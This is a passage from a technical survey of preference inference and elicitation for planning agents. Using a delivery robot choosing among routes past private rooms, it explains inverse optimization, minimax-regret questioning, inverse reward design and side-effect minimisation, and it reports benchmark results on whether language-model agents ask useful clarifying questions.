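The last step may be risky for an agent that people rely on, because an action gets the lowest possible cost when the observed plans provide no evidence about it. For example, if no past deliveries went near an isolation room, entering one would get that lowest cost.

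Sometimes no set of costs makes all the preferred plans optimal. In one of Morales and colleagues' examples, one plan goes from X to Z by way of Y, and another goes from X to Y by way of Z, although direct roads exist. The first plan can be optimal only if the road from X to Y costs less than the road from X to Z, and the second only if it costs more. The same problem arises with a single plan if it contains an unnecessary action. Every action costs at least 1, so the plan would always cost less without that action.

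For Morales and colleagues, the algorithm has to give up on such plans. But an unnecessary action, like the ladder in the tea story, can be a clue to a goal that the person hasn't mentioned, and no change to the action costs will supply that goal.

They tested the algorithm on four standard planning domains, with collections of 10, 100 and 1,000 plans and a 30-minute limit. For comparison, they gave every action a cost of 1. In a bartending domain with 10 plans, equal costs made 17% of the plans optimal, while the algorithm's costs made all of them optimal when it used 100 alternatives per plan. That share fell to 65% with 100 plans and 8% with 1,000. On a navigation grid with 10 plans, the algorithm's share rose from 43% with 10 alternatives per plan to 81% with 1,000. In a transport domain, it made 16% of the plans optimal, compared with 10% for equal costs, and ran out of time with more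 alternatives.

The success rate fell partly because Morales and colleagues drew the plans at random from 100 that a planner had produced for each problem, so the plans did not reflect a single set of preferences. A real overseer's plans might conflict less. The test also measured only how many observed plans became optimal, not whether costs learned from one set of a person's choices would predict her next choice, which is what an agent needs.

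Learning a separate cost for every action also requires much more evidence than learning a weight for each attribute. In an office with 40 private rooms, the algorithm would have to learn 40 costs, and it couldn't use a choice involving one room to estimate the cost of another. If all the rooms share one cost, the algorithm can use every choice to estimate it, but a shared cost cannot represent an overseer who minds some rooms much more than others.

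### When the preferred plan rests on a false belief

Changing the costs is only one way to make a rejected plan the best one. *Counterfactual Reasoning in Automated Planning*, a survey by Pozanco, Borrajo and Veloso (2026), covers methods that change the available actions, the starting situation or the goal. Model reconciliation, for example, changes what a person believes the actions do. The survey finds that most methods allow only one kind of change and cannot compare it with the others. An agent that can only adjust costs will therefore attribute every rejection to a difference in costs.

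The amounts in the linear inequality have to be the ones the overseer had in mind, even if they are wrong. Suppose she wrongly believes that movers have slowed route A to 18 minutes. She is then comparing $18+3w$ for A with $14+w$ for B. B has the lower total for any positive $w$, so her choice gives no information about $w$.

In some cases, no single set of costs or rewards is right for both the overseer's understanding of the task and the real task. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, describe a robot that can press one of two switches, one leading to a safe outcome and the other to an unsafe one. Its supervisor has the switches mixed up. Any reward she would accept as correct makes the robot press the unsafe switch, because she believes that switch is the safe one. So there is no "true" reward to recover, but her expectation that the robot will end up safe still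 makes sense whichever switch leads there.

Their algorithm therefore looks for the expectations behind a stated reward and leaves the reward itself alone. It describes behaviour by *occupancy frequencies*. The number $x(s,a)$ is how often the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, with later visits counting for less. Finding the best behaviour is then a *linear program*, a problem of maximising a weighted sum under linear constraints:

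$$\max_x \sum_{s,a} x(s,a)\,r(s,a)$$

$$\text{such that}\quad \sum_a x(s,a)=\delta(s,s_0)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}x(s',a')\,T(s',a',s)\ \text{ for every state } s$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $T(s',a',s)$ is the probability that action $a'$ leads from $s'$ to $s$. The discount factor $\gamma$ reduces the value of later steps, and $\delta(s,s_0)$ is 1 for the starting state and 0 for any other. Under the constraint, the agent can leave a state only as often as it arrives or starts there.

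Mechergui and Sreedharan assume that the person expects the robot to behave optimally in her model, wants it to visit certain states, and wants it to stay out of certain others. The algorithm goes through these steps:

1. Solve the linear program in the person's model to find the best value she could expect from her stated reward.
2. For each state, check whether any behaviour that achieves this value visits it. If none does, she may want the robot to avoid that state. (If some did, and she objected to the state, she would have noticed a problem with her reward.)
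3. For each state, check whether any behaviour that achieves this value leaves it out. If none does, she may want the robot to visit it.
4. In the robot's own model, look for behaviour that avoids every state she may want avoided and visits every state she may want visited. Each exception adds a penalty, and the linear program minimises the total.
5. If the total is zero, adopt that behaviour. Otherwise, ask her about the states that caused the penalties, treat her answers as firm, and try again.

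Suppose again that the overseer thinks the office doors on route A are locked, so she expects the robot to take B. The algorithm lists every place on B as possibly required and every other place as possibly forbidden. Because the robot can take B, it proposes B without asking her any questions. The robot finds the plan she wants but never learns that a room costs her 5 minutes.

That becomes a weakness if B is closed. The robot would have to ask whether it must avoid a particular room on A, and neither yes nor no would be accurate, because she doesn't forbid the room but would accept a longer route to stay out of it. The version of the algorithm that Mechergui and Sreedharan tested deals only with states to visit and states to avoid, so it can't represent how much extra distance she would accept to avoid a room.

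They tested the method on five kinds of small grid world, with up to 144 cells. On average it asked between 1.4 and 14.3 questions, depending on the type and size of grid, and took less than four minutes. A simplified version of *inverse reward design*, a method that treats the stated reward as evidence about a true one, took under a second but violated between 0.9 and 6 of the person's expectations on average. A third method, which chooses its questions to limit the worst possible regret, solved none of the problems in 30 minutes.

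The new algorithm violated no expectations, but the set-up guaranteed this because the algorithm had full access to the simulated person's model and always received correct answers to its questions. The inverse-reward method could not ask questions, so the comparison shows the value of asking as much as the value of the algorithm.

### Checking an agent with a few comparisons

An overseer who only wants to know whether an agent will choose well doesn't need to learn the agent's exact weights. In *Value Alignment Verification*, Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2020) compare the problem to designing a driving test, with a short set of questions that any agent can answer. They call an agent *exactly value aligned* if every policy that is optimal under its own reward is also optimal under the human's. An agent is $\epsilon$-*value aligned* if its regret is at most $\epsilon$ from every starting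 state.

In the delivery example, a robot is exactly aligned with the overseer if it assigns a room a cost between 2 and 6. She can check this by asking it to compare A with B and B with C. If it prefers B both times, it will choose B in this building, whatever exact cost it assigns. Asking it to compare A with C would add nothing, because an aligned robot could give either answer. By contrast, finding a cost between 0 and 10 to within 0.1 would take about seven comparisons, even if each one halved the remaining range.

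Brown and colleagues construct the test in the same way for larger problems. They write an inequality for every choice between an optimal action and a worse one, then use linear programming to remove any that follow from the rest. In a small grid world where a robot must reach a goal without falling into water, two comparisons were enough. One checked that the robot preferred reaching the goal to wandering on land, and the other that it preferred walking on land to entering the water.

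The test can be even shorter if the overseer will tolerate some regret. Brown and colleagues leave out comparisons between plans whose values differ by less than $\epsilon$. The overseer's costs for B and C are 19 and 20, so if she accepts a loss of up to 2 minutes, she can drop that comparison and ask only about A and B. A robot that assigns rooms a cost of 10 would pass and then choose C, which is one minute worse for her than B.

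These examples assume that the overseer's weights are available. Brown and colleagues also built tests in a driving simulator from preferences between pairs of manoeuvres, which a program supplied in place of a human. Preferences beyond the first 50 improved the tests very little. The best tests were completely accurate, and one of them needed only six of the 100 questions collected. In a small pilot study that used real people's preferences, the test was 72% accurate.

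They also prove that, in principle, a test in two environments can establish $\epsilon$-alignment for every environment with the same states and reward, even if the actions and their effects differ. But the tester must be able to construct both environments freely and see everything the robot would do in them. An overseer of an office robot could do neither, though a developer working with simulations might come closer.

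All the guarantees based on comparisons require the agent to be *rational*, meaning that it acts optimally for some fixed reward. That reward must be a weighted sum of attributes that the human also uses. The language models that Cedro and colleagues tested fit this description badly, because the price they put on an hour's wait changed with the wording of the question. An agent's answers must also match its actions. Some of the shopping agents described a choice as frugal when a cheaper product was available, and such an agent could pass a test of stated preferences and still shop badly.

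Watching what an agent does avoids the problem with stated preferences, but it cannot give certainty. Brown and colleagues point out that an agent whose policy involves chance may act well in a situation once and differently the next time it arises. They therefore treat tests based on actions as rules of thumb, although one such test was nearly always right in their grid worlds.

### Choices that vary from day to day

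An overseer isn't perfectly consistent either. Suppose she chooses between A and B on ten mornings and picks B nine times and A once, when she is in a hurry. If the robot requires all ten choices to be optimal, the only cost that works is exactly 2, where the routes tie, so the one hurried choice cancels most of the evidence from the other nine. LACFIP<sup>k</sup> would have the same difficulty if it used weights, because it maximises the number of optimal plans and counts tied plans as optimal.

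Another approach allows for choices that fall short of optimal and looks for the costs that make the total shortfall as small as possible. *An Inverse Optimization Approach to Measuring Clinical Pathway Concordance* (2019) does this for the paths patients take through care, minimising the sum of the squared shortfalls. The approach needs a rule against setting every cost to zero, because all paths would then be equally good and nothing would fall short. On the overseer's ten mornings, it also gives a price of 2, since the shortfall at that price is zero.

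A better fit comes from the logistic curve that researchers use to estimate the prices of language models. If the probability of choosing B rises with the advantage of B over A, which is $2w-4$, then

$$P(\text{B})=\frac{1}{1+e^{-b(2w-4)}}$$

where $b$ is how strongly she responds to an advantage of one minute. Choosing B nine times in ten implies that $b(2w-4)=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. With $b=1$, her price is 3.1, and with $b=0.5$ it is 4.2. A price of 5 requires $b$ to be about 0.37. The ten mornings cannot separate an overseer who has a strong preference and chooses carelessly from one who has a weak preference and chooses carefully.

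The overseer's choices between other pairs of routes can separate her price from $b$. If she picks each of two routes about half the time, her price is the one that makes the two routes equally good, whatever $b$ is. So the robot learns more by offering her a pair she finds hard to choose between than by offering A and B again.

### A preference that fits no price

Noise makes the overseer's weight on rooms uncertain, but some choices are inconsistent with any weight. Route D takes 13 minutes and passes through 2 rooms. It is Pareto-optimal, but no weighted sum of minutes and rooms makes it the best route. If the overseer sees all four routes and picks D, preferring D to A requires a weight above 3, and preferring D to B requires a weight below 1.

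The robot could choose the cost per room that comes closest to explaining her choice. At 2 per room, D costs 17 while A and B cost 16, so her choice looks only one minute worse than the best. If the robot adopts this value, it will never propose D, however often she asks for it, even though an agent might put a one-minute difference down to noise.

It should take a repeated contradiction as evidence that something other than the price is wrong. The overseer may have a false belief about one of the routes, which the robot can check by telling her the facts. If she still wants D, at least three other explanations are possible, and each would make sense of her choice:

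- **A missing attribute.** At her price of 5, the routes cost 25, 19, 20 and 23. If D has some advantage that nobody listed and it is worth more than 4 minutes to her, D is the best route. It might pass the post room, for example.
- **A deadline.** If the parcel is due in 13 minutes, B and C both arrive late. A penalty of more than 4 for being late puts them behind D, which already beats A at 5 per room.
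- **A price that changes with the number of rooms.** D wins if the second room adds less than 1 minute to the cost, the third adds more than 3, and the first two together cost less than 7. She may think that two interruptions are acceptable but three are too many.

The overseer's choice of D doesn't show which of these explanations is right, and they lead to different plans in the next building, so the robot will have to ask. Brown and colleagues mention newer techniques that let a robot detect when its existing attributes cannot explain a person's input, and then request input about the missing one. These techniques work only if a contradiction appears. If nobody had found route D, the overseer might have picked B, which fits any price between 2 and 6, and the robot would have had no reason to doubt its weighted sum.

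### Can language models find a hidden goal in a plan?

The methods above need a formal model of the task, but people usually give an assistant instructions in ordinary sentences. A language model might be able to work out what someone wants from a plan she describes, much as a colleague would. In *Do You Even Know What I Want?*, Sikes and Sreedharan (2026) tested this with hidden goals. In their motivating example, a customer asks her bank's chatbot to pay the rent. She expects it to schedule a credit-card payment for the end of the month, but it pays immediately from her current account and leaves her overdrawn.

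They generated 500 problems in five standard planning domains, such as stacking blocks and operating satellites. In each problem, the simulated person had several goals, four or five on average, and the robot knew only some of them. The person also held a few false beliefs about the starting situation, so her plan would have worked if her beliefs were true, but it failed in reality. They gave the language model the task as the robot understood it, the person's beliefs about the starting situation, and her plan, and asked it to list all her goals.

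No model produced clarifying questions unprompted. In a second experiment, Sikes and Sreedharan instructed the models to write questions first. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, was given the true goals and generated the replies in the person's place. The table shows how often a model's final answer was correct, meaning it included every hidden goal and no invented ones.

| Domain | Gemma-4-26B, no questions | Gemma-4-26B, with questions | Qwen3.5-27B, no questions | Qwen3.5-27B, with questions |
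|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 18% | 55% | 27% | 35% |
| Childsnack | 24% | 32% | 25% | 22% |
| Driverlog | 32% | 42% | 45% | 45% |
| Rovers | 29% | 39% | 56% | 52% |
| Satellite | 8% | 9% | 15% | 16% |

Without questions, the models often found some of the hidden goals. In the Rovers domain, for instance, Qwen identified 75% of the individual goals but recovered the complete set in only 56% of problems. Questions helped Gemma in every domain, though only slightly in the satellite domain, and clearly helped Qwen only in the blocks domain. One reason the gains weren't larger is that the answers to the questions led the models to add goals the person didn't have. The share of responses with an invented goal rose from 17% to 33% for Gemma and from 11% to 36% for Qwen.

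DeepSeek, which simulated the person, gave unreliable answers. It sometimes listed all the goals outright, which left nothing to infer, and sometimes said there were no more goals when there were. A real person might give better answers, or might not be able to state her goals so precisely. Some runs also failed to finish, so the percentages with and without questions don't cover exactly the same problems. The models are of moderate size, and Sikes and Sreedharan have not yet tested paid ones, so stronger systems may do better.

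The experiment also did not directly test whether weights can be inferred, because the researchers removed all action costs from the problems. Finding a hidden goal is arguably easier than finding weights, because each goal is either present or absent and the plan often contains an action that would be pointless without it. For example, one model generated a question about whether the person wanted a picture because the plan for a rover included calibrating a camera. An overseer's choice of route B doesn't reveal the weights in this way, since it is consistent with a range of them.

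An ordinary planning program could catch some of the models' mistakes by simulating the person's plan in her own model, as in *Goal Alignment*, and removing any suggested goal that is false when the plan ends. It cannot remove facts that just happen to be true at that point, such as where the rover is parked, so the agent would still have to ask the person about those.

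## What should the agent ask, and what should it propose if doubt remains?

Once the overseer has picked B over A and C, the robot knows well enough how much she minds it going through a private room to choose a route in this building. It could ask for a more exact figure, but answering would take her some time and wouldn't change the route.

A question is worth asking only if at least one possible answer would change the agent's plan. Many sensible-sounding questions fail this test, including one about wear on the lift. An answer that makes no difference today may still be useful later, if the robot expects to work in another building where a smaller difference in her price would change the best route.

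### Minimising the worst regret

Boutilier and several colleagues turned this idea into a procedure. Boutilier, Patrascu and colleagues (2006), in *Constraint-based Optimization and Utility Elicitation using the Minimax Decision Criterion*, represent what the agent knows as the set $W$ of all weights that the person might still have. They don't say how likely each one is. The *maximum regret* of a plan $\pi$ is the most she could lose by accepting it:

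$$MR(\pi,W)=\max_{w\in W}\Bigl[C_w(\pi)-\min_{\pi'}C_w(\pi')\Bigr]$$

The *minimax-regret plan* is the one with the smallest maximum regret. The agent uses it in a loop:

1. Find the minimax-regret plan for the current set $W$.
2. If its maximum regret is within an agreed tolerance, propose it and stop.
3. Otherwise, ask the person to choose between two plans, picking the pair that promises to reduce the maximum regret most.
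4. Remove from $W$ every weight that contradicts her answer, and go back to step 1.

Suppose the robot knows only that a room is worth between 0 and 10 minutes to the overseer. With one unknown weight, a plan's regret is always largest at one end of the range. If a room is worth 10 minutes, A comes to 40 minutes for her and C to 20, so A's maximum regret is 20. If a room is worth 0, C comes to 20 and A to 10, so C's maximum regret is 10. B's regret is 4 at either end. If the robot had to decide now, it would therefore propose B, which could lose her at most 4 minutes.

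If a maximum regret of 4 is too much, the robot can ask her to compare any of three pairs. If it asks about A and B and she picks A, her price is below 2 and A is certainly best. But if she picks B, her price could still be 10 and the maximum regret is still 4. Asking about B and C has the same weakness. A and C tie at a price of 3.33, so asking about them lowers the maximum regret to 2.67 whichever she picks. Her price is 5, so she picks C. When the robot then asks about B and C, she picks B.

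| What the robot knows about the price | Maximum regret of A | of B | of C | Plan it would propose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between 0 and 10 | 20 | 4 | 10 | B |
| Above 3.33, after she picks C over A | 20 | 4 | 2.67 | C |
| Between 3.33 and 6, after she picks B over C | 8 | 0 | 2.67 | B |

With a tolerance of 3 minutes, the robot would have stopped after one question and proposed C, which is 1 minute worse for her than B. It has to ask both questions if the tolerance is zero, and even then it doesn't know whether a room is worth 3.5 minutes or 5.9.

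A real planner cannot list every plan, so Boutilier and colleagues find the minimax-regret plan by playing the planner against an imaginary opponent. The opponent objects to the planner's choice by picking the weights and rival plan that maximize its regret. If the planner starts with A, the opponent picks a price of 10 and route C. The planner switches to C, which does well against that objection, and the opponent picks a price of 0 and route A. The planner then chooses B, the best reply to both objections, with a regret of 4. The opponent can't find an objection that raises the regret above 4, so the search ends. In random problems with 30 variables, the planner needed an average of 47 objections, out of about 28 million billion possible.

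Testing every possible question would also take too long in a large problem. As a shortcut, Boutilier and colleagues suggest comparing the plan the agent would propose with the rival that makes it look worst. They expected this to work well but did not test it. Their experiments used *bound questions*, which ask whether one number is above or below some value, as in "Would you accept five extra minutes to avoid a room?"

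### How many questions it takes

In a car-rental problem with 150 unknown numbers, Boutilier and colleagues reduced the possible loss from about 18% of the value of the best car to below 2% with 80 questions, and almost to zero with 160. In a house-buying problem, about 120 questions reduced it from 40% to under 5%. In both problems, the questions were only about numbers that affected either the current proposal or its strongest rival. Another method, always halving the widest remaining range, is mathematically guaranteed to make steady progress but did much worse, because it used questions on cars that nobody could rent.

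The researchers acknowledge that few people would answer 80 questions to hire a car, but they made the problems large on purpose and see such numbers as reasonable when the stakes are high. The exact calculation took 83 seconds per question in the car problem, but stopping it after 5 seconds shortened the wait without making the questions less useful.

Regan and Boutilier extended the method to tasks in which an agent takes many actions with uncertain results. They generated 20 small problems, each with 50 unknown rewards. On average, fewer than 100 questions were enough to find a provably optimal policy, and fewer than 50 to find a nearly optimal one. At that point the ranges of the unknown rewards still added up to 68% of their original width. Halving the widest range each time instead reduced the total width to 16%, so the agent learned more about the person's rewards, but it reduced regret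 more slowly.

They also tried a problem about sharing computing resources between two servers, with 900 combinations of situation and action. Regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions, which covered only 12% of the combinations.

A common alternative to minimax regret is *maximin*, which picks the plan with the lowest cost in the worst case. In the office, A could cost as much as 40, B 24 and C 20, so maximin picks C. It doesn't account for the fact that C would waste 10 minutes of the overseer's time if she didn't mind the rooms. Regan and Boutilier found that maximin led to worse policies and less useful questions.

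All these results come from simulated users who always answered correctly, and a mistake could go uncorrected. If the overseer accidentally picked C over B, the robot would conclude that her price is above 6 and propose C with a maximum regret of zero, when she would in fact lose a minute. The robot would not detect the error, because it only asks questions that her earlier answers leave open, and a wrong answer to such a question never contradicts them.

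The questions can also be hard to understand. Regan and Boutilier point out that people may confuse a situation's own value with its value as a way to reach other situations. An overseer asked to rate a corridor might rate it highly because it leads to the post room. Comparing whole routes avoids this confusion, but she has to consider more at once.

### Weighing the answers by how likely they are

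Minimax regret ignores how likely each price is, so it gives a price of 10 the same consideration as a price of 4. A *Bayesian* agent gives every possible price a probability and picks the plan with the lowest average cost. The *value of information* of a question is how much the agent expects the answer to reduce that average.

If every price between 0 and 10 is equally likely, the average price is 5 and the routes cost 25, 19 and 20 on average. The robot would again take B. To value the question about B and C, it works through both answers:

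1. She picks B with probability 0.6. Her price is then below 6 and averages 3, so B is the best route, at an average cost of 17.
2. She picks C with probability 0.4, and C costs 20.
3. The overall average is 0.6 × 17 + 0.4 × 20 = 18.2, which is 0.8 less than 19.

| Question | Maximum regret after the less helpful answer | Average saving in minutes |
|---|---|---|
| A or B? | 4 | 0.4 |
| B or C? | 4 | 0.8 |
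| A or C? | 2.67 | 0.67 |

The Bayesian agent first asks about B and C, since that saves the most on average, while an agent that wants to limit the worst case first asks about A and C.

The Bayesian calculation also shows when to stop asking. Knowing her exact trade-off would let the robot save her only 1.2 minutes on average compared with always taking B. If each comparison takes her a minute, the robot should ask nothing. With minimax regret, whoever sets the tolerance decides when the agent stops asking.

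Boutilier and colleagues give several reasons for avoiding probabilities. Reasonable ones are hard to find for a wide range of users, and the calculations soon become unmanageable. A plan that is good on average is also little comfort to someone for whom it turns out badly. They mention that clients of automated purchasing systems have complained about this because they wanted a guaranteed limit on what they might have missed.

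But that guarantee depends on the limits of the range, which someone also has to choose. If the robot allowed for prices up to 30 instead of 10, the maximum regret of B would rise to 24 and the robot would propose C. Any upper limit above 16 would lead it to propose C, however unlikely such prices are. A Bayesian agent could give a price of 30 a probability of 1%, which would hardly affect its choice.

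Minimax regret has another odd property, which Boutilier and colleagues acknowledge. Adding a plan that the agent would never choose can change which of the other plans it prefers. With prices from 0 to 16.5, the robot proposes C over B because C's maximum regret is 10 and B's is 10.5. If route E is added, with its 9 minutes and 8 rooms, the robot switches to B. E is a terrible choice at high prices, but at a price of 0 it beats C by 11 minutes, which raises C's maximum regret to 11.

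An agent could combine the approaches by using rough probabilities to choose its questions, where a poor guess only wastes a little time, and using regret to decide when a plan is safe to propose. Boutilier and colleagues also suggest this.

### Do language-model agents ask about what matters?

These procedures start from a list of what the agent doesn't know. An agent that works from a short request has no such list and must first think of what might be missing. *From Questions to Decisions* tests this with Ask2Decide, a set of 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers or assigning nurses. The agent gets a brief request and a set of records. An *operator* has facts that the records omit or get wrong. The agent can ask questions and run an optimisation program before it submits a plan.

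Each hidden fact has a label that says how much it matters. A plan's *loss* is 1 if nobody could carry it out, and otherwise the fraction by which it falls short of the best plan, up to 1. For a hidden fact $h$, let $\theta$ be the problem without the fact and $\theta_h$ the problem with it. The label is the loss of the safest plan for an agent that doesn't know which problem it faces:

$$\Delta_h=\min_x\max\{\ell(x;\theta),\ \ell(x;\theta_h)\}$$

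This is minimax regret with only two possibilities. It is zero if one plan is best in both.

In the candy-blending task, the records give the wrong prices for both glucose syrup and maltose. The price of glucose syrup changes the profit but not the best blend, so its label is 0. An agent that lacked only the true glucose price would still expect a profit of $3,250, when the best possible is $2,800. An agent that lacked only the true maltose price would expect $5,110 and choose a different blend. The label for maltose is 0.093, which means that even the safest blend could fall 9.3% short. In both cases, the error in the forecast is a poor guide to how much profit the agent could lose by not knowing the price.

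A fact can also matter only once the agent knows other facts. In a task about door-to-door rides, the records leave out a rule that no ride may last longer than 25 minutes. The rule's label is 0 for an agent that knows only the records and 0.141 for one that knows all the other hidden facts. An agent that dropped every question with no immediate effect on its plan would never discover this rule.

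The researchers tested whether agents ask about the right things by adding *twins*, facts that sound important but don't change the best plan. In the ride task, vehicle 1 has to be back by 10:00 and vehicle 2 by 10:40, but only vehicle 1's deadline affects the plan. Of the tasks' 235 hidden facts, 95 are twins. An agent that asks about everything would learn twins as often as relevant facts.

The main experiment used a simulated operator that answered only questions about specific objects, so an agent couldn't just ask whether there was anything else it should know. The table gives the results for four models, with lower losses being better.

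| Model | Questions per task | Loss of first plan, facts hidden | Loss of first plan, facts given | Relevant facts learned | Twins learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

The models could mostly solve the problems once they had the facts, but they didn't get the facts by asking. When they had to ask, between 58% and 98% of their first plans were impossible to carry out. They learned relevant facts only slightly more often than twins, and no more often on the 17 large tasks with a proven best plan. On those tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the relevant facts and 39% of the twins.

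The rule against general questions probably makes the agents look worse than they would in an office, where a colleague might well answer "Is there anything unusual today?" The researchers also ran each model only once per task and describe the benchmark as ongoing work.

The researchers based the simulated operator on real people. Nineteen participants played the operator in 79 sessions, covering 22 of the tasks, with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash as the planner. The participants received the hidden facts as notes and could see whether each plan would work. In 43% of their replies to wrong plans, they rejected the plan or gave a hint without stating the fact that would have corrected it. An ordinary language model playing the operator withheld the fact in only 7% of such replies. Tests that use ordinary language models as simulated users may therefore overstate how easily an agent can recover from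 a bad plan.

Even an unexplained rejection is useful. After up to two revisions, the four models' average losses fell to between 0.42 and 0.62. If the overseer knows the other routes and rejects A without giving a reason, the robot can infer that her price is above 2. B and C then both have a maximum regret of 4, and the robot can resolve the tie by asking her to choose between them.

Ask2Decide is only partly a test of whether agents discover what people value. Of its 235 hidden facts, 21 (9%) change the objective, and ten of those are twins. The researchers' examples are facts about the world, such as a new price or a flight that will arrive early, rather than one person's view of how much a delay matters. Most of the loss also comes from plans that break an unknown rule, whereas a wrong weight leads to a plan that works but isn't the best one available. The results show that current agents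 are poor at working out which missing information could change a plan, but they don't measure how much an overseer would lose because an agent failed to ask about her weights.

### What to propose without an answer

If the overseer is busy or asleep, or if the questions would take more time than they save, the agent can use one of several rules that each give up some efficiency to avoid a larger loss. The table shows how many minutes the overseer would lose in the office under each rule, compared with her best route, for four prices she might put on a room. The robot knows only that her price is between 0 and 10.

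| Rule | Route | Loss at 0 per room | Loss at 1 | Loss at 5 | Loss at 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the stated price of 1 | A | 0 | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Minimise the maximum regret | B | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Disturb as little as possible | C | 10 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
| Offer A and C, and let her pick | A or C | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The minimax-regret plan protects the overseer against a loss of up to 20 minutes, but wastes 2 minutes if the stated value was right. On a single delivery, that is worthwhile unless the robot has strong reasons to trust the stated value. Over hundreds of deliveries, the wasted minutes add up, and at some point they outweigh the burden of asking a question.

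### Reading the stated costs in context

The robot may narrow the range without asking, by considering what the overseer was looking at when she set her costs. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, treat a stated reward as evidence about what the person wants, not as the definition of it. In their example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it where there is only dirt and grass. The robot later meets lava, which her reward doesn't mention, and drives through it.

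Their method assumes that people choose costs that work well in the situation they have in mind. Let $\tilde w$ be the stated weights, and $\tilde\pi$ the plan that those weights lead to in that situation. In simplified form, the probability that someone with true weights $w^*$ would state $\tilde w$ is

$$P(\tilde w\mid w^*)\propto e^{-\beta\,C_{w^*}(\tilde\pi)}$$

where $\beta$ says how good she is at choosing costs. The agent then works backwards with Bayes' rule to find which true weights are likely. All weights that would have made the same plan best in the original situation come out about equally likely, whichever of them she wrote down.

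If the overseer set the price of a room at 1 while she thought the doors on route A were locked, she was comparing only B with C, so the robot can infer only that her price is below 6. Now that A is open, the maximum regret over that range is 8 for A, 4 for B and 10 for C, so the robot takes B. If she had set the same price while comparing all three routes, the robot could infer that her price is below 2, and A would be the right choice.

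This makes the stated price equivalent to a choice between plans. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the same equivalence to speed up an otherwise very demanding calculation. The agent works out what behaviour the stated reward would produce in the original situation, then treats that behaviour as though the person had demonstrated it. The more it trusts her skill at setting rewards, the more of these demonstrations it counts.

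The agent still has to choose a plan using the weights that remain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have it avoid places whose value is very uncertain. In their simulated world, Alice's reward gives no usable information about lava, so the robot goes round it. The robot also avoids lava in a harder version, where it has no category for lava and receives only unfamiliar sensor readings. In another test, two sensors that have always indicated the same target locations begin to give different ones. A robot that literally follows the stated reward goes to places that only one sensor indicates as a target, while the cautious robot goes to a place that both indicate.

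The same caution would make the robot go round a harmless strip of new paving, and how much efficiency it loses depends on how it measures risk. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, including assuming the worst for each place separately, assuming the worst for a whole route, and comparing each place with a familiar baseline. Judging each place separately is the most pessimistic, because the robot may assume a different set of weights at every step, even though the overseer has only one set.

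The method requires the agent to know a good deal about the overseer. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) explicitly assumes that the agent knows which rewards she could have stated and how the system she had in mind would respond to each. If the robot wrongly thinks she knew A was open, it will interpret her cost of 1 as a firm preference for A.

### Leaving alone what nobody mentioned

An agent can also try to change as little as possible beyond what the goal requires. Klassen, McIlraith and Muise (2022), in *An AI Safety Threat from Learned Planning Models*, define a *side effect* as any change a plan causes in the world that the goal didn't explicitly call for. They describe three quantities that a planner can minimise in addition to reaching its goal:

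- the number of facts that the plan changes
- the number of goals that the plan puts out of reach for other people, animals or machines
- the number of goals that those others would no longer reach if they kept to their usual way of acting

In the paper's example, a robot truck has to reach a factory but leaks oil wherever it goes, and a beaver and a raccoon can't cross the oil. The goal mentions only the factory, so the shortest plan is to drive straight there. A planner that counts the animals' blocked goals also cleans up just enough patches of oil to let them through. A planner that counts changed facts can't tell which patches block the animals.

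For this to work, the planner's description of the world must include oil. If it doesn't record which private rooms the robot disturbs, minimising side effects won't keep the robot out of them. Someone must also list the goals that others might have, which Klassen and colleagues did by hand. They say that the algorithms need to be faster and don't yet account for the cost of each action. This is a serious gap if the overseer cares about time as well as private rooms, because the planner treats a short detour the same as a long one.

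Later results indicate roughly how much longer such plans can be. Klassen, Muise and McIlraith, in *Towards Human-Aware AI via Planning with Epistemic Preferences*, describe the side-effect planner as one that adds a preference against each possible side effect. They then added preferences about what other agents believe, for example that they should hold true beliefs. In one problem about spreading secrets, the plan grew from 4 steps to 11, and in a larger one it grew from 7 to 32. Each of the four kinds of preference they added made the plans longer in all nine problems.

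These figures are only a rough guide to how many extra steps it takes to avoid physical side effects. The preferences concerned beliefs, and the researchers' definition of the best plan did not favor shorter plans, so the plans could be longer than necessary. Penalizing each step would prevent the most extreme detours, but someone would then have to decide how many extra steps are worth taking to avoid a side effect.

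If the agent can ask a few questions, an easier option is to ask the user which features of the world it may safely change. Klassen and colleagues describe work by Zhang, Durfee and Singh that takes this approach. If the overseer says that the robot may disturb an empty meeting room, the robot no longer has to go round it.

### Offering several plans

If the overseer has a moment to look at a screen, the agent can show her several plans and let her choose. Klassen and colleagues attribute this approach to Nguyen and others, whose planner generates a varied set of plans when it doesn't know the user's preferences. Unlike the other rules, this approach can prevent harm that the agent cannot represent. For example, the overseer might avoid route A because she knows it passes a room where someone is recording a podcast.

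The plans need to differ in ways she might care about. Three versions of route A that use different lifts would give her nothing to decide. The best set can also leave out the plan that is safest on its own. B is the safest single route, but if the robot can show only two, it should show A and C, which limits the possible loss to 2.67 minutes. Showing B with either A or C leaves a possible loss of 4 minutes, at one end of the price range or the other. Choosing between A and C is also the first question the robot would ask her to limit her regret, but here her answer also decides the route.

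This method requires her attention, and Klassen and colleagues warn that choosing among plans may take more human effort than is available. Reading three lines about minutes and rooms takes a few seconds, but comparing three long and complicated plans could take more time than the best one would save.

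## Do people notice the disagreement when they are shown the plan?

An agent may show its overseer only the plan it has chosen and wait for her approval. Even if the screen lists both route A's 10 minutes and its 3 private rooms, it doesn't show her whether the robot had a better option.

Sukkerd and colleagues designed an explanation that supplies the missing option. It is a *contrastive explanation*, which compares the proposed plan with a named alternative and says what each gains and loses. The planner builds it in four steps:

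1. Pick one attribute and set a target that is better than what the proposed plan achieves.
2. Search for the plan that meets this target at the lowest cost on the other attributes.
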